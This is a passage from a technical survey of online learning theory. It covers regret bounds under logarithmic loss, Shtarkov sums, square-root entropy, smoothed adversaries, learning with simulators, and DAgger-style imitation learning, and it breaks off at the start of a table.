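When a forecast q is close to zero, a tiny change in it can change the loss a great deal, because the slope of −ln q is 1/q in absolute value. One remedy, for two outcomes, is to replace every forecast q with δ + (1 − 2δ)q. This raises any loss by at most −ln(1 − 2δ), which is about 2δ, and limits the slope to 1/δ. The general theory for convex losses then bounds the regret by about

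2δ + (2/δ) R_seq(F).

The linear forecasts f(x) = (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2, where w and x have length at most 1, have sequential Rademacher complexity at most 1/(2√n). With the best δ, this gives a regret bound of about 2.8 n^(−1/4), or 0.28 at 10,000 rounds. Rakhlin and Sridharan obtained the same rate, up to logarithms, from sequential covers in 2015. The same paper gives an explicit algorithm for this class with regret of order n^(−1/2), again up to logarithms, so the bound from covers was far from tight.

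Chaining ought to help, but it fails without truncation. After the swap in the order of play, the learner's best reply is to forecast the opponent's distribution q itself. If we replace a forecaster f by a nearby covering tree v, the error in round t is proportional to

(f(y) − v(y)) / q(y).

Since y is drawn from q, the average of 1/q(y) is 2 for any q. A tiny probability makes the ratio huge but the outcome rare. The average of 1/q(y)², however, can be arbitrarily large. If one outcome has a probability of 0.001, that average is about 1,000. An argument with a single tolerance can use just the average error, but chaining bounds each correction using its squares.

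### Self-concordance

Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, gave up chaining and found a way to use a single tolerance without truncation. Let

z = f(y)/q(y) − 1,

the proportion by which f's probability for the outcome exceeds the learner's. The learner's loss minus that of f is then ln(1 + z).

Under squared error, a quadratic penalty offset the lucky gains of predictors far from the average outcome. The curvature of log loss gives a quadratic penalty too, but a fixed multiple of (f − q)² is too small when the slope is very large. What helps is that the curvature of −ln q is 1/q², the square of the slope, so the two grow together. More precisely, the logarithm is *self-concordant*: its third derivative is at most twice the second derivative to the power 3/2, in absolute value. From this property Bilodeau and colleagues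 derive

ln(1 + z) ≤ φ(z), where φ(z) = z − (|z| − ln(1 + |z|)).

The term z has mean zero when y is drawn from q. The bracketed term is a penalty that behaves like z²/2 when z is small and like |z| when z is large.

For any λ up to about 0.31, the average of exp(λφ(z)) is at most 1, however close q is to 0 or 1. The exponential argument for a finite list therefore works as it did under squared error and gives a total of at most 3.23 times the logarithm of the list's size. To pass from F to a cover, note that φ changes by at most twice the change in z. If a covering tree matches f within γ at every step, the error is at most 2γ/q(y), which averages 4γ. Together,

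Vₙ(F) ≤ 4γ + 3.23 ln N_∞(γ, F, n) / n for every γ > 0.

If the sequential entropy grows as γ^(−p), the best choice of γ gives a rate of n^(−1/(p+1)). Bilodeau and colleagues also state that, up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order R_seq(F)^(2/3), where R_seq(F) is the sequential Rademacher complexity. The proof is again non-constructive.

For Lipschitz forecasts of m features, no learner can achieve a faster rate than n^(−1/(m+1)). The lower bound relies on rare events. In an example with one feature and 10,000 rounds, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 200 cells, and the probability of outcome 1 at the centre of each cell is either 0.00125 or 0.005. If the inputs are random cell centres, each cell comes up about 50 times and produces on average at most 0.25 ones. In most cells the learner sees only zeros and can hardly tell the two probabilities apart. Confusing them raises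 the loss per round by 0.002 or 0.003 under log loss, depending on which is true, but by only 0.000014 under squared error. This is why the rate for one feature is n^(−1/2) under log loss and n^(−2/3) under squared error. The rate does not improve if the inputs are random, or if the learner knows that some forecaster in the class gives the true probabilities.

### Equal entropy, unequal regret

The linear forecasts and Lipschitz forecasts of two features both have sequential entropy of order γ^(−2), up to logarithms, so the regret bound is n^(−1/3) for both classes. The bound is tight for the Lipschitz class, but an algorithm achieves regret of order n^(−1/2) for the linear class. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that sequential entropy alone cannot determine the minimax regret under log loss, although it does under absolute error, up to logarithms.

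Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, compare an even closer pair, the linear forecasts and the forecasts |⟨w, x⟩|, again with w and x in the unit ball. The two classes have sequential entropy of the same order at every tolerance, but their rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3) respectively, up to logarithms. At 10,000 rounds, these rates are 0.01 and 0.046, ignoring constants and logarithms.

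The difference is how many forecasts can be close to zero at once. Suppose the inputs are perpendicular unit vectors. For any selection of them, some w makes |⟨w, x⟩| zero on the selection and slightly positive on the rest, so the opponent can hide rare events as in the cells above. But (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2 is close to zero only if w points almost directly away from x, which is possible for only one of the inputs at a time. An ordinary cover does not capture such differences, because it treats the step from 0.001 to 0.011 like the step from 0.500 to 0.510, although the first changes the loss on outcome 1 by 2.4 and the second by 0.02.

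### Shtarkov sums

In 1987, Yuri Shtarkov published an exact formula for the minimax total regret when there are no inputs. The weather example has eight possible sequences over three days. Adding up the larger of P_A and P_B for each sequence gives 1.68. The learner's probabilities for the eight sequences add up to 1, so on at least one sequence the better forecaster's probability is at least 1.68 times the learner's. If the learner makes its probabilities proportional to the eight larger values, this ratio is exactly 1.68 on every sequence. The minimax total regret is therefore ln 1.68, or 0.52. Bayesian mixing does better than this on the sequence in the table but worse after three dry days, where its regret is 0.67.

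Liu and colleagues extend the formula to inputs that an opponent chooses. Let x be a tree of inputs in which the outcomes determine the path. The *contextual Shtarkov sum* of F on x is

S(F | x) = Σ_y sup_{f∈F} P_f(y | x(y)),

where the sum runs over all sequences y of n outcomes and x(y) is the sequence of inputs on the corresponding path. They prove that

Vₙ(F) = sup_x (1/n) ln S(F | x)

for every class, with no conditions on it, for any finite number of outcomes and even for forecasters that use the whole history. The proof swaps the order of play. On a fixed tree, the opponent then looks for the distribution of y that maximises its entropy plus the expected logarithm of the best P_f, and the maximum is ln S(F | x). Some classes don't satisfy the conditions for the swap, so Liu and colleagues first mix every forecast with a little uniform guessing and then let the amount tend to zero.

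On the bisecting tree, for instance, every sequence of labels has a threshold that predicts it with certainty. The sum is 2ⁿ, and the regret is ln 2 per round, the same as for always forecasting ½. For the linear forecasts, an opponent with enough coordinates can show n perpendicular unit vectors. The best w for any sequence then has all its components equal to 1/√n or −1/√n, and the sum is (1 + 1/√n)ⁿ. Over 10,000 rounds the total regret is therefore at least 99.5, which confirms that the rate n^(−1/2) cannot be improved. (Liu and colleagues state the lower bound as √n/4, or 25.)

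The formula also shortens the argument from covers. Take a cover that matches every forecast within α at each step, and replace each number v in it with (v + α)/(1 + 2α). A forecaster's probability for either outcome is then at most 1 + 2α times that of its covering tree. Over n rounds the factor is at most (1 + 2α)ⁿ. Each tree's probabilities for all the sequences add up to 1, so S(F | x) is at most (1 + 2α)ⁿ times the number of trees, and

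Vₙ(F) ≤ ln(1 + 2α) + ln N_∞(α, F, n) / n.

This bound gives the same rates as the bound of Bilodeau and colleagues but has smaller constants. For example, if the entropy is exactly 1/α and n = 10,000, the new bound is 0.028, compared with 0.072 for the old one.

Liu and colleagues also derive an optimal learner. For each possible next outcome, it computes the largest Shtarkov sum over all trees of future inputs, given the history and that outcome, and it forecasts in proportion to these sums. The number of sequences to add up doubles with every remaining round, so the learner is impractical when many rounds remain. Even with an exact formula, the regret of a given class can be hard to find. For the linear forecasts, Liu and colleagues have no direct proof that ln S(F | x) is at most of order √n, up to logarithms, and they infer this bound from the regret that the separate algorithm achieves.

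### Square-root entropy

A cover can still give the right rate if it measures distance in a way that suits log loss. For two outcomes, Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, define a *sequential square-root cover* at tolerance α as a set of number-valued trees such that for every f and every path some tree v in the set satisfies

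|√fₜ(y) − √vₜ(y)| ≤ α for both outcomes y and every step t.

The *square-root entropy* H_sq(α) is the logarithm of the size of the smallest such cover, for the tree of inputs that makes this size largest. Under this distance, 0.001 and 0.011 are 0.073 apart, while 0.500 and 0.510 are only 0.007 apart.

Square roots repair chaining because they remove the dangerous denominator. The proof bounds ln(f/q) by a function that behaves like 2(√(f/q) − 1) when f is below q, minus a small multiple of that function's square. The error from replacing f by v is now at most proportional to

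|√f(y) − √v(y)| / √q(y).

Squaring this and averaging over y drawn from q cancels q(y) and leaves the sum of (√f(y) − √v(y))² over the two outcomes, which is at most 2α² however small q(y) is. The subtracted square serves as the quadratic penalty. Its coefficient is of order 1/ln n, which is one source of logarithms in the result.

Up to constants and logarithms, the total regret n Vₙ(F) is at most

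1 + nδ + √n ∫_δ^γ √H_sq(α) dα + H_sq(γ)

for any δ < γ. This has the same form as the bound for squared error. If H_sq(α) grows as α^(−p), the rate is n^(−2/(p+2)) for p ≤ 2 and n^(−1/p) for p > 2. Jia and colleagues also prove that every class with at least this much square-root entropy has regret of order at least n^(−2/(p+2)), up to logarithms. The square-root entropy therefore determines the rate whenever p ≤ 2. This covers the linear forecasts, for which p = 2, and so yields the correct n^(−1/2) from an entropy bound.

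The next table compares the two entropies on the classes discussed above and one more, ignoring logarithmic factors. If two forecasts differ by at most α², their square roots differ by at most about α, so a class with ordinary entropy γ^(−p) at scale γ has square-root entropy of order at most α^(−2p) at scale α. Classes with many forecasts near zero reach this bound.

| Forecasts | Ordinary entropy | Square-root entropy | Minimax regret |
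|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, 1 feature | 1/γ | 1/α² | n^(−1/2) |
| (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2 | 1/γ² | 1/α² | n^(−1/2) |
| \|⟨w, x⟩\| | 1/γ² | 1/α⁴ | n^(−1/3) |
| Lipschitz, 2 features | 1/γ² | 1/α⁴ | n^(−1/3) |
| Lipschitz, 4 features, all values between 7/16 and 9/16 | 1/γ⁴ | 1/α⁴ | n^(−1/4) |

The square-root entropy separates the linear forecasts from their absolute-value counterparts, which the ordinary entropy could not do. For p > 2, however, classes with the same square-root entropy can still have different rates. With an entropy of 1/α⁴, the theorems of Jia and colleagues place the rate between n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/4), and the table contains classes at both ends. When all probabilities are near ½, log loss behaves like squared error, and a very rich class has rate n^(−1/4). When the richness comes from forecasts near zero, the single-tolerance bound of Bilodeau and colleagues is better than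 chaining and matches the lower bound of n^(−1/3). A quantity that determines the rate for every class would have to distinguish these two cases.

Jia and colleagues give another example where their bound fails, this time without inputs. In a *renewal process*, the gaps between successive 1s are independent draws from the same distribution, like the lifetimes of light bulbs replaced as they burn out. The minimax total regret against all such processes is of order √n, but their square-root entropy is at least of order n, so the bound is uninformative. The entropy is this large because of the path on which no bulb ever burns out. A forecaster may give failure a probability of either 0 or ½ at each age, which makes 2ⁿ patterns, and the cover must match them all on this path. It must match even the forecasters with many ½s, although they give the path a tiny probability and so add almost nothing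 to the Shtarkov sum.

Jia repeats both limitations in the 2026 thesis. More recent papers address easier settings or particular classes. *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (Wu and Szpankowski, 2026) and *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) restrict how the opponent can choose inputs (see the next section). *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) finds the order of the regret for forecasters that apply a logistic function to a weighted sum of all past outcomes, when the limits on the weights' sizes have a finite sum. If only k weights can be nonzero, the regret is of order k ln n / n, as for an ordinary model with k parameters.

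## Sequences that are partly random

The bisecting opponent needs increasingly precise control over its inputs, which few real opponents have. For example, a sensor adds noise to its measurements, and a spammer doesn't decide everything that a mail server adds to a message. A very small amount of randomness in the inputs restores, or nearly restores, the rates of independent data if the learner knows something about where the randomness comes from.

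### A complexity for each process

The symmetrisation proof for dependent data replaces each random pair of examples with the worst fixed pair, which discards any randomness in the data. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, keep the pairs random. A coin toss decides which member of each pair counts as the past for later pairs, as in the random trees of Kuznetsov and Mohri.

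Exchanging the members of the first pair, Z₁ and Z′₁, now has two effects. It reverses the sign of the first difference, and it makes all later pairs follow from Z′₁ instead of Z₁. Together these amount to a change of names, so the expectation stays the same. Carrying this out for every sequence of coin tosses produces a random tree. The *distribution-dependent sequential Rademacher complexity* of F under a process P is the average over these trees:

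R_seq(F; P) = E_x E_ε sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ εₜ f(xₜ(ε)).

If the opponent may use only certain processes, the minimax regret is at most twice the largest value of R_seq(ℓ∘F; P) among them.

When the data are drawn independently from one distribution, every node of the tree is a fresh draw. The points along each path then form an ordinary independent sample, so the complexity equals the classical Rademacher complexity, averaged over samples. For any process, the average over random trees cannot exceed the value on the worst tree, so R_seq(F; P) ≤ R_seq(F).

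The set of processes can also express limits that don't involve chance. For example, the opponent may have to choose each input within 0.1 of the previous one. With linear losses, and weights and inputs in the unit ball, total regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most 28, compared with 100 for an unrestricted opponent.

In *hybrid* learning, the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and an opponent chooses the labels. Rakhlin and colleagues show that the classical complexity determines the regret to within a factor of 2, whatever labels the opponent chooses. For thresholds over 10,000 rounds, the learner makes between 79 and 158 extra mistakes, compared with the 5,000 that the bisecting opponent forces. Their result assumes that the learner knows the input distribution. Lazaric and Munos, who introduced the hybrid setting in 2009, had proved a total regret bound of order √(dn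 ln n) for classes of VC dimension d without that assumption.

Rakhlin and colleagues also let the opponent choose the inputs, but add uniform noise of total width γ to each one. To handle thresholds, divide the line into bins of width γ/n³. Two given inputs share a bin with probability at most 1/n³, so the probability that any two of the n inputs do is at most 1/(2n). If no two inputs share a bin, the thresholds at the edges of the bins produce every pattern that the full class can. The infinite class therefore behaves like a list of about n³/γ rules, and the total regret is at most

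2 + √(2n (4 ln n + ln(1/γ))).

(The published proof omits the factor of 2 from symmetrisation, but subtracting ½ from every loss makes up for it.) At n = 10,000, this is 912 mistakes for γ = 0.01 and 1,075 for γ = 10⁻⁹. Even the smaller amount of noise stops the bisection after about 30 rounds.

### Smoothed adversaries

A *smoothed adversary* must draw each input xₜ from a distribution pₜ whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a base distribution μ. It can choose pₜ after seeing the whole past, and it chooses the labels freely. With μ uniform on [0, 1] and σ = 0.01, it can draw uniformly from any interval of length 0.01, but it can't pick a particular point. At σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from μ, and as σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. The idea comes from Spielman and Teng's explanation of why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite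 its exponential worst case.

Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, give a simple way to produce such an input from independent draws:

1. Draw k independent points from μ.
2. Keep each point z with probability σpₜ(z)/μ(z), which is at most 1 because of the limit on the density.
3. If any points remain, show a random one of them. Otherwise, draw xₜ from pₜ directly.

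On average, a point passes the second step with probability σ, and a point that passes has distribution pₜ, so the opponent's sequence keeps its distribution. All k points fail with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ e^(−σk), so with k = (2 ln n)/σ, the probability that this happens in any of the n rounds is at most 1/n. Otherwise, every input belongs to a pool of nk independent draws from μ. This *coupling* uses about as few draws as possible, because if pₜ is μ restricted to a set of probability σ, all k draws miss the set with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ.

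The random tree can now take all its labels from the pool, and because the pool is finite, even the worst such tree has bounded complexity. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (eN/d)^d patterns on a pool of N points. Its Littlestone dimension on the pool is therefore at most d log₂(eN/d), which grows only logarithmically in 1/σ.

Thresholds produce N + 1 patterns on a pool of N points, so the finite-class bound gives a total regret of at most 2 + √(2n ln(nk + 1)). The table shows this bound for 10,000 rounds and two values of σ.

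| σ | Draws per round | Size of pool | Extra mistakes, from the coupling | Extra mistakes, from a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 1.85 million | 539 | 322 |
| 1/1,023 | 18,845 | 188 million | 619 | 357 |

Making the opponent about a hundred times more precise raises the bound by only 15%. The last column is for an explicit learner of the kind Rakhlin and colleagues suggest for noisy inputs. It runs exponential weights on n²/σ thresholds, spaced so that μ gives each gap the same probability. No pₜ can then give a gap a probability above 1/n², so the expected number of pairs of inputs that share a gap is at most 1/2, and the best of these thresholds does almost as well as the best threshold overall.

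Some dependence on σ is unavoidable. At σ = 1/1,023, the opponent can divide the interval into 1,023 equal cells and draw uniformly from any cell it chooses. It can then play the game on 1,023 whole numbers from the section on thresholds, in which it forces about 126 extra mistakes. For a class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty had proved an upper bound of order √(dn ln(n/σ)) and a lower bound of order √(dn ln(1/σ)).

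Block and colleagues extend the upper bound to real-valued predictors, using the ordinary fat-shattering dimension in place of the sequential one. If this dimension grows as δ^(−p) at scale δ, the average regret is of order n^(−1/2) for p < 2 and n^(−1/p) for p > 2, up to powers of ln n and ln(1/σ). The same rates hold for independent data. Functions of bounded variation have p = 1, so their rate is n^(−1/2), although they cannot be learned against an unrestricted opponent.

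A more direct proof would compare the tree with the classical Rademacher complexity of the whole pool. Adding the unused points, each with its own random sign, can only increase the expected maximum because the signs average zero. But the pool is k times larger than the sample, which increases the bound by a factor of √k. For thresholds, the bound is about 2,170 mistakes at σ = 0.1, and at σ = 1/1,023 it exceeds the number of rounds. Block and colleagues prove that any bound proportional to the classical complexity under μ has this weakness for some classes. In their example, μ puts most of its probability on a point where all predictors agree, so the class has low complexity under μ, but the opponent avoids that point.

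### The cost of fast algorithms

A grid is practical for thresholds, but for a class of VC dimension d the corresponding list has up to about (n/σ)^d members. Block and colleagues therefore consider learners with an *optimisation oracle*, a routine that takes weighted examples and returns the member of F with the lowest total loss. In practice, the oracle would be an ordinary training procedure.

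In each round, the first algorithm draws inputs from μ for all remaining rounds, gives them random signs, and adds them to the real data. For yes-or-no labels, it then makes two oracle calls to determine its prediction. The second algorithm is proper. It adds simulated examples with Gaussian weights to the past data and plays whatever the oracle returns, so it needs only one call per round.

For classification, both have a total regret of order √(dn ln n / σ), so a hundredfold reduction in σ multiplies this bound by ten. Some of this growth is unavoidable for proper learners. Even with an exact oracle, a proper learner needs a total running time of order at least 1/√σ, up to logarithms, to keep its regret below n/200 on every class of at most 1/σ predictors. At σ = 10⁻¹², this is about a million steps. If running time doesn't matter, the number of rounds a learner needs is governed by ln(1/σ),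 which is about 28 for the same σ. Block and colleagues leave open whether improper learners can do better.

### What the learner has to know

The learner above can draw from μ. A learner that doesn't know μ may do no better than guessing. The opponent can choose a random bisecting path of n ≤ 1/σ inputs in advance and let μ be the uniform distribution on those inputs. Each input then has a density of n relative to μ, which is within the allowed limit of 1/σ. At σ = 0.001, a learner that doesn't know μ makes 500 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds, although some threshold makes none.

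More recent results replace knowledge of μ with other kinds of information. The table gives total regret up to constants, assuming exact simulators, for classes of VC dimension d, or of a similar dimension in the last row.

| Inputs | What the learner has | Labels | Total regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | All inputs in advance | Adversarial | √(dn) | √(dn) |
| Independent | A known set of labelling functions | Adversarial, from that set | √(d⋆n) + √(dn), up to logarithms | √(dn) |
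| Any process | n simulated series | A fixed rule in F | d ln n | d |
| Any process | Any finite number of simulated series | A fixed rule outside F | n | n |
| Any process | Simulated continuations of the past | Any fixed rule | √(dn) | √(dn) |
| Independent, log loss | No further information | Adversarial | (d + 1) ln n | ln n |
| Smoothed, log loss, μ unknown | No further information | Random, from a forecaster in F | √(dn/σ), up to logarithms | Nearly the same for some classes |

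*Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* showed in October 2025 that inputs don't have to be random if they are announced in advance. For thresholds on 10,000 distinct inputs announced this way, the minimax regret exactly equals the classical complexity, which is 79 mistakes.

### Independent inputs and restricted labels

In *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (March 2026), Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim looked for a fast algorithm for hybrid learning with an unknown input distribution. An earlier algorithm that used an optimisation oracle had a total regret of order √d n^(3/4), up to logarithms, instead of √(dn). At 10,000 rounds, n^(3/4) is 1,000 and √n is 100.

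The opponent must choose a labelling function rₜ from a fixed set before it sees xₜ. The learner sees the whole function after the round, so it can test every predictor against rₜ on all past inputs, not just one. The number d⋆ in the table is the VC dimension of the losses that pairs of a predictor and a labelling function can produce. The algorithm makes on the order of n² oracle calls over the whole game.

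The √(dn) lower bound comes from ordinary statistical learning, so the remaining question is whether the guarantee must depend on the set of labelling functions. If that set contains every possible function, d⋆ can be infinite, and the guarantee then gives no bound, though the slower n^(3/4) algorithm still works.

### A simulator in place of independence

Good simulators, such as weather models, exist for many dependent processes. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) allows inputs from any process that the learner can simulate. A rule f⋆, fixed before the process runs, provides the labels. An opponent who bisects towards a fixed cut-off produces the same inputs every time, so the learner can find them all by simulating the process once.

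Suppose f⋆ belongs to F. The learner simulates N series and takes one input from a random step of each. It then lists every way F can label these inputs and trains one predictor per labelling. One labelling agrees with f⋆, and its predictor disagrees with f⋆ on average on a fraction of order d/N of the steps in a new series. Dependence between steps doesn't affect this bound, because the expected number of disagreements is the sum of the probabilities of disagreement at each step. With N = n, exponential weights on these predictors has a total regret of order d ln n.

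Real simulators are imperfect. Voitovych and colleagues measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the simulator's expected extra log loss over a whole series compared with the true process. The error adds terms of order

dD + nD / log₂(1 + N/n)

to the regret. With D = 1 and 10,000 rounds, even a million simulated series reduce the second term only to about 1,500. A lower bound of nearly the same form shows that some problems really are this hard.

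If f⋆ lies outside F, simulated series may not help at all. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 could be divided into far more pieces than there are simulated series, and the process could pick a piece at random and bisect within it, moving left or right according to an irregular rule f⋆. Each series has a threshold that fits all its labels, but the real series almost certainly falls in a piece that contains no simulated series, so the learner can only guess its labels.

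A simulator that can continue from the real past solves this problem. In this example, the next simulated input lies to the left or right of the current one, so the learner can infer the current label from it. In general, the learner simulates many possible futures, attaches random signs to them, and uses an optimisation oracle as in the algorithm for smoothed adversaries. This method runs in polynomial time and has total regret of order √(dn(1 + D)), even when f⋆ is outside F. A lower bound of order √(nD) shows that the dependence on D is of the right order.

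Voitovych and colleagues also construct one simulator for all processes that a computer can generate within a given polynomial time. It produces only whole series, so f⋆ must belong to F. The average regret then tends to zero for every such process, even though the learner doesn't know which one it faces. How fast it does so depends on the process.

### Log loss with independent inputs

For log loss, Wu and Szpankowski assume that the inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution and let the opponent choose the labels after seeing all the inputs. Their forecasters use a yes-or-no rule to divide the inputs into two regions and give each region its own probability. For example, a bank might use one probability of default for credit scores below a cut-off and another for scores above it. For such threshold forecasters, Wu and Szpankowski's bound on the total regret over 10,000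 rounds is about 86. An opponent who also chose the inputs could force a total regret of 6,931, or ln 2 per round.

The proof uses a *stochastic sequential cover*. This is a fixed list of predictors, each of which sees only the inputs so far. With probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs, every rule in the class agrees with some predictor on the list in all n rounds. The same list must work for every input distribution. Wu and Szpankowski construct one whose size has a logarithm of at most

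7d(1 + ln n) + ln(3/δ),

where earlier constructions needed order d ln² n. For rules that answer 1 on at most d points, any such list has a logarithm of at least d ln(n/d), so the new size has the right dependence on n.

The construction divides a unit of probability among the possible label sequences, round by round. Take the rules that equal 1 at a single point, together with the rule that is always 0. Both labels remain possible as long as all labels have been 0, and splitting the probability equally each time would leave the all-zero sequence with only 2⁻ⁿ. Wu and Szpankowski instead weight each sequence by the number of sets of rounds, including the empty set, whose labels can be changed in any combination without leaving the class. After t rounds, the all-zero sequence has weight t + 1 and every other possible sequence has weight 2. The all-zero sequence therefore receives a share of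 (t + 1)/(t + 3) in round t and ends with

6/((n + 2)(n + 3)),

which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ at n = 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provided this weighting argument.

Representing the probabilities as intervals on a line and placing evenly spaced points on it turns them into a finite list, since every long enough interval contains a point. Independence makes all orders of the inputs equally likely. On average over these orders, round t adds at most order d/t to the error, for a total of at most order d ln n. An opponent who controlled the order could force a large error in nearly every round.

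The improvement doesn't hold for all real-valued classes. Wu and Szpankowski give a one-parameter family of logistic functions for which the logarithm of the size of any such list, at tolerance 1/n, is at least of order ln² n.

### Log loss with an unknown base distribution

Also in November 2026, Liu and Roy studied log loss against a smoothed adversary when the learner doesn't know μ. They assume that some forecaster in the class gives the labels' true probabilities, which makes the labels easier to predict. Their algorithm for adversaries who adapt to everything so far divides the game into epochs. In each epoch, it runs a Bayesian mixture over a cover that fits the inputs seen before the epoch, and it keeps all forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1.

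If the entropy of the class, measured on square roots of probabilities, is of order d ln(1/ε) at tolerance ε, the total regret is of order √(dn/σ) up to logarithmic factors. This bound is useful for infinite classes such as threshold forecasters, but it is poor for finite classes, because plain Bayesian mixing has a total regret of at most ln|F| on any inputs.

With d = 1 and n = 10,000, √(dn/σ) is 316 at σ = 0.1 and 3,162 at σ = 0.001. The bound grows as a power of 1/σ because the learner doesn't know μ. At n = 1/σ the bound is of order n, and it can't be much smaller, since an opponent with a secret base distribution can bisect for that many rounds. Liu and Roy prove that their bounds are essentially tight for some natural classes. Earlier work achieved faster rates with a known μ.

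## Imitation with an expert who labels the learner's states

An expert who is available during training can label states that recorded demonstrations miss. The learner acts, and the expert gives the correct action for the states the learner reaches. The training data then depend on the learner's earlier mistakes, and sequential complexity can handle this kind of dependence.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed the standard method of this kind, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation).

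1. The expert drives first, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states that it visits.
3. The expert labels those states with the correct actions, and the learner adds them to its data.
4. The learner trains a new policy on all the data so far and returns to step 2.

At the end, the learner keeps the policy that did best in validation. In one variant, the expert controls a random share of the steps, and this share shrinks each round. Expert control stops poor early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

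Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A human player supplied the correct steering, and the policy was a linear function of the colours in a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Supervised training on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike. With an earlier method, which mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

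In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of Mario pressed up against one. A policy trained on these recordings often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to escape.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting recognition task, where DAgger raised the share of correctly read characters from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this task, a mistake changes only the part of the next input that records the previous letter.

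### The cost of one mistake

To convert errors into lost reward, we use u, the largest expected loss of reward from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a car drifts on a wide road, the expert can steer it back to the middle, so u is small. But one wrong turn on a cliff road can lose the reward from the rest of the episode, so u can be as large as H when the reward per step is between 0 and 1.

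Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and let ℓ(s, π) be the probability that π takes a different one. Ross and colleagues compare the learned policy π̂ with the expert by changing drivers one step at a time. Imagine that π̂ drives for the first t steps and the expert drives for the rest. If π̂ instead hands over one step earlier, the states up to step t have the same distribution, and only the action at step t can differ. The change in expected reward is therefore at most u times the probability of a disagreement at that step. Adding up all H steps gives

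J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ uH E_{s∼d_π̂} ℓ(s, π̂).

The average on the right is over the states that π̂ itself visits.

### From regret to reward

Online learning can control this average. In round i, the learner commits to a policy πᵢ, runs it for an episode, and asks the expert about the state sᵢ at one randomly chosen step. (DAgger asks about every step, but one is enough for the argument.) After n rounds, the learner returns one of its policies at random. Its expected error is the average error of π₁,…,πₙ, each on its own states, so

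imitation gap ≤ uH × (best error in Π on the visited states + regret + sampling error),

where Π is the class of policies with which we compare the learner.

The sampling error arises because the expert labels only n states. Its expected value is zero, since the loss at sᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the error of πᵢ on the states it visits. The differences between these losses and errors form a martingale difference sequence, so with probability at least 1 − δ their average is at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

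The regret term needs more care, because in the online protocol the learner sees the input before it predicts, and here it commits to a policy before it sees any state. An improper learner can get around this. Its policy specifies, for every possible state, the distribution over actions that the online learner would choose if shown that state. The regret bound allows the next input to depend on this whole plan, so it still applies, and

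E[J(π⋆) − J(π̂)] ≤ uH × { E inf_{π∈Π} (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(sᵢ, π) + 2 R_seq(ℓ∘Π) }.

This inequality combines two known theorems, the recovery argument of Ross and colleagues and the regret bound of Rakhlin and colleagues.

If a single fixed policy generated all the data, the episodes would be independent and the classical complexity would be enough. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the classical complexity for this case, with independent starting conditions. In DAgger, each new policy depends on all earlier labels, so the states it visits also depend on them.

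### The size of the bound

With 1,000 policies, 10,000 episodes of 50 steps, and u = 1, the finite-class bound gives a complexity of at most 0.037 and a regret of at most 0.074. Multiplying this regret bound by uH = 50 gives a regret term of about 3.7 reward units, where an episode can earn at most 50. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability adds about 1.2 units for sampling error. Bringing the regret term down to 0.1 would take about 14 million episodes.

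Some of this looseness is easy to remove. The losses on the sampled states are 0 or 1 for each policy in Π, so the centring trick used for the mail filters halves the regret term, to 1.9. Using exponential weights halves it again, to 0.93.

Such a bound is useful for showing how the guarantee scales, though it poorly predicts how well a trained policy will drive. For fixed u, the regret term grows in proportion to the length of the episode but only logarithmically with the number of policies. The bound also identifies policy classes that might cause trouble. Suppose each policy brakes when an obstacle is closer than some distance θ. These are threshold rules, so the regret against arbitrary states is 1/2, or 25 reward units, and the general theory guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

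Real environments are less adversarial than the bisecting opponent. A driving simulator, for example, behaves the same way in every episode, so the distribution of states changes only because the learner's policy does.

### Why the learner has to mix policies

DAgger is a proper learner, since it plays a single member of Π throughout each episode once the expert hands over control. Ross and colleagues guarantee that it has low regret when the loss is strongly convex in the policy, such as squared steering error with a penalty on the weights. A loss that counts disagreements with the expert lacks this convexity. For every H ≥ 3, *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) constructs an environment, an expert and a policy class for which every proper learner's regret under this loss stays above a positive constant. This holds however many rounds the learner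 plays, even if it chooses its policies at random.

An example shows how this can happen with two policies, one that always turns left and one that always turns right. The expert turns left at the first step. At every later step, the correct action is the opposite of whichever turn was taken first. The table gives the share of wrong actions for H = 50.

| Policy that drives | Its own error | Error of "always left" on the same states | Error of "always right" on the same states |
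|---|---|---|---|
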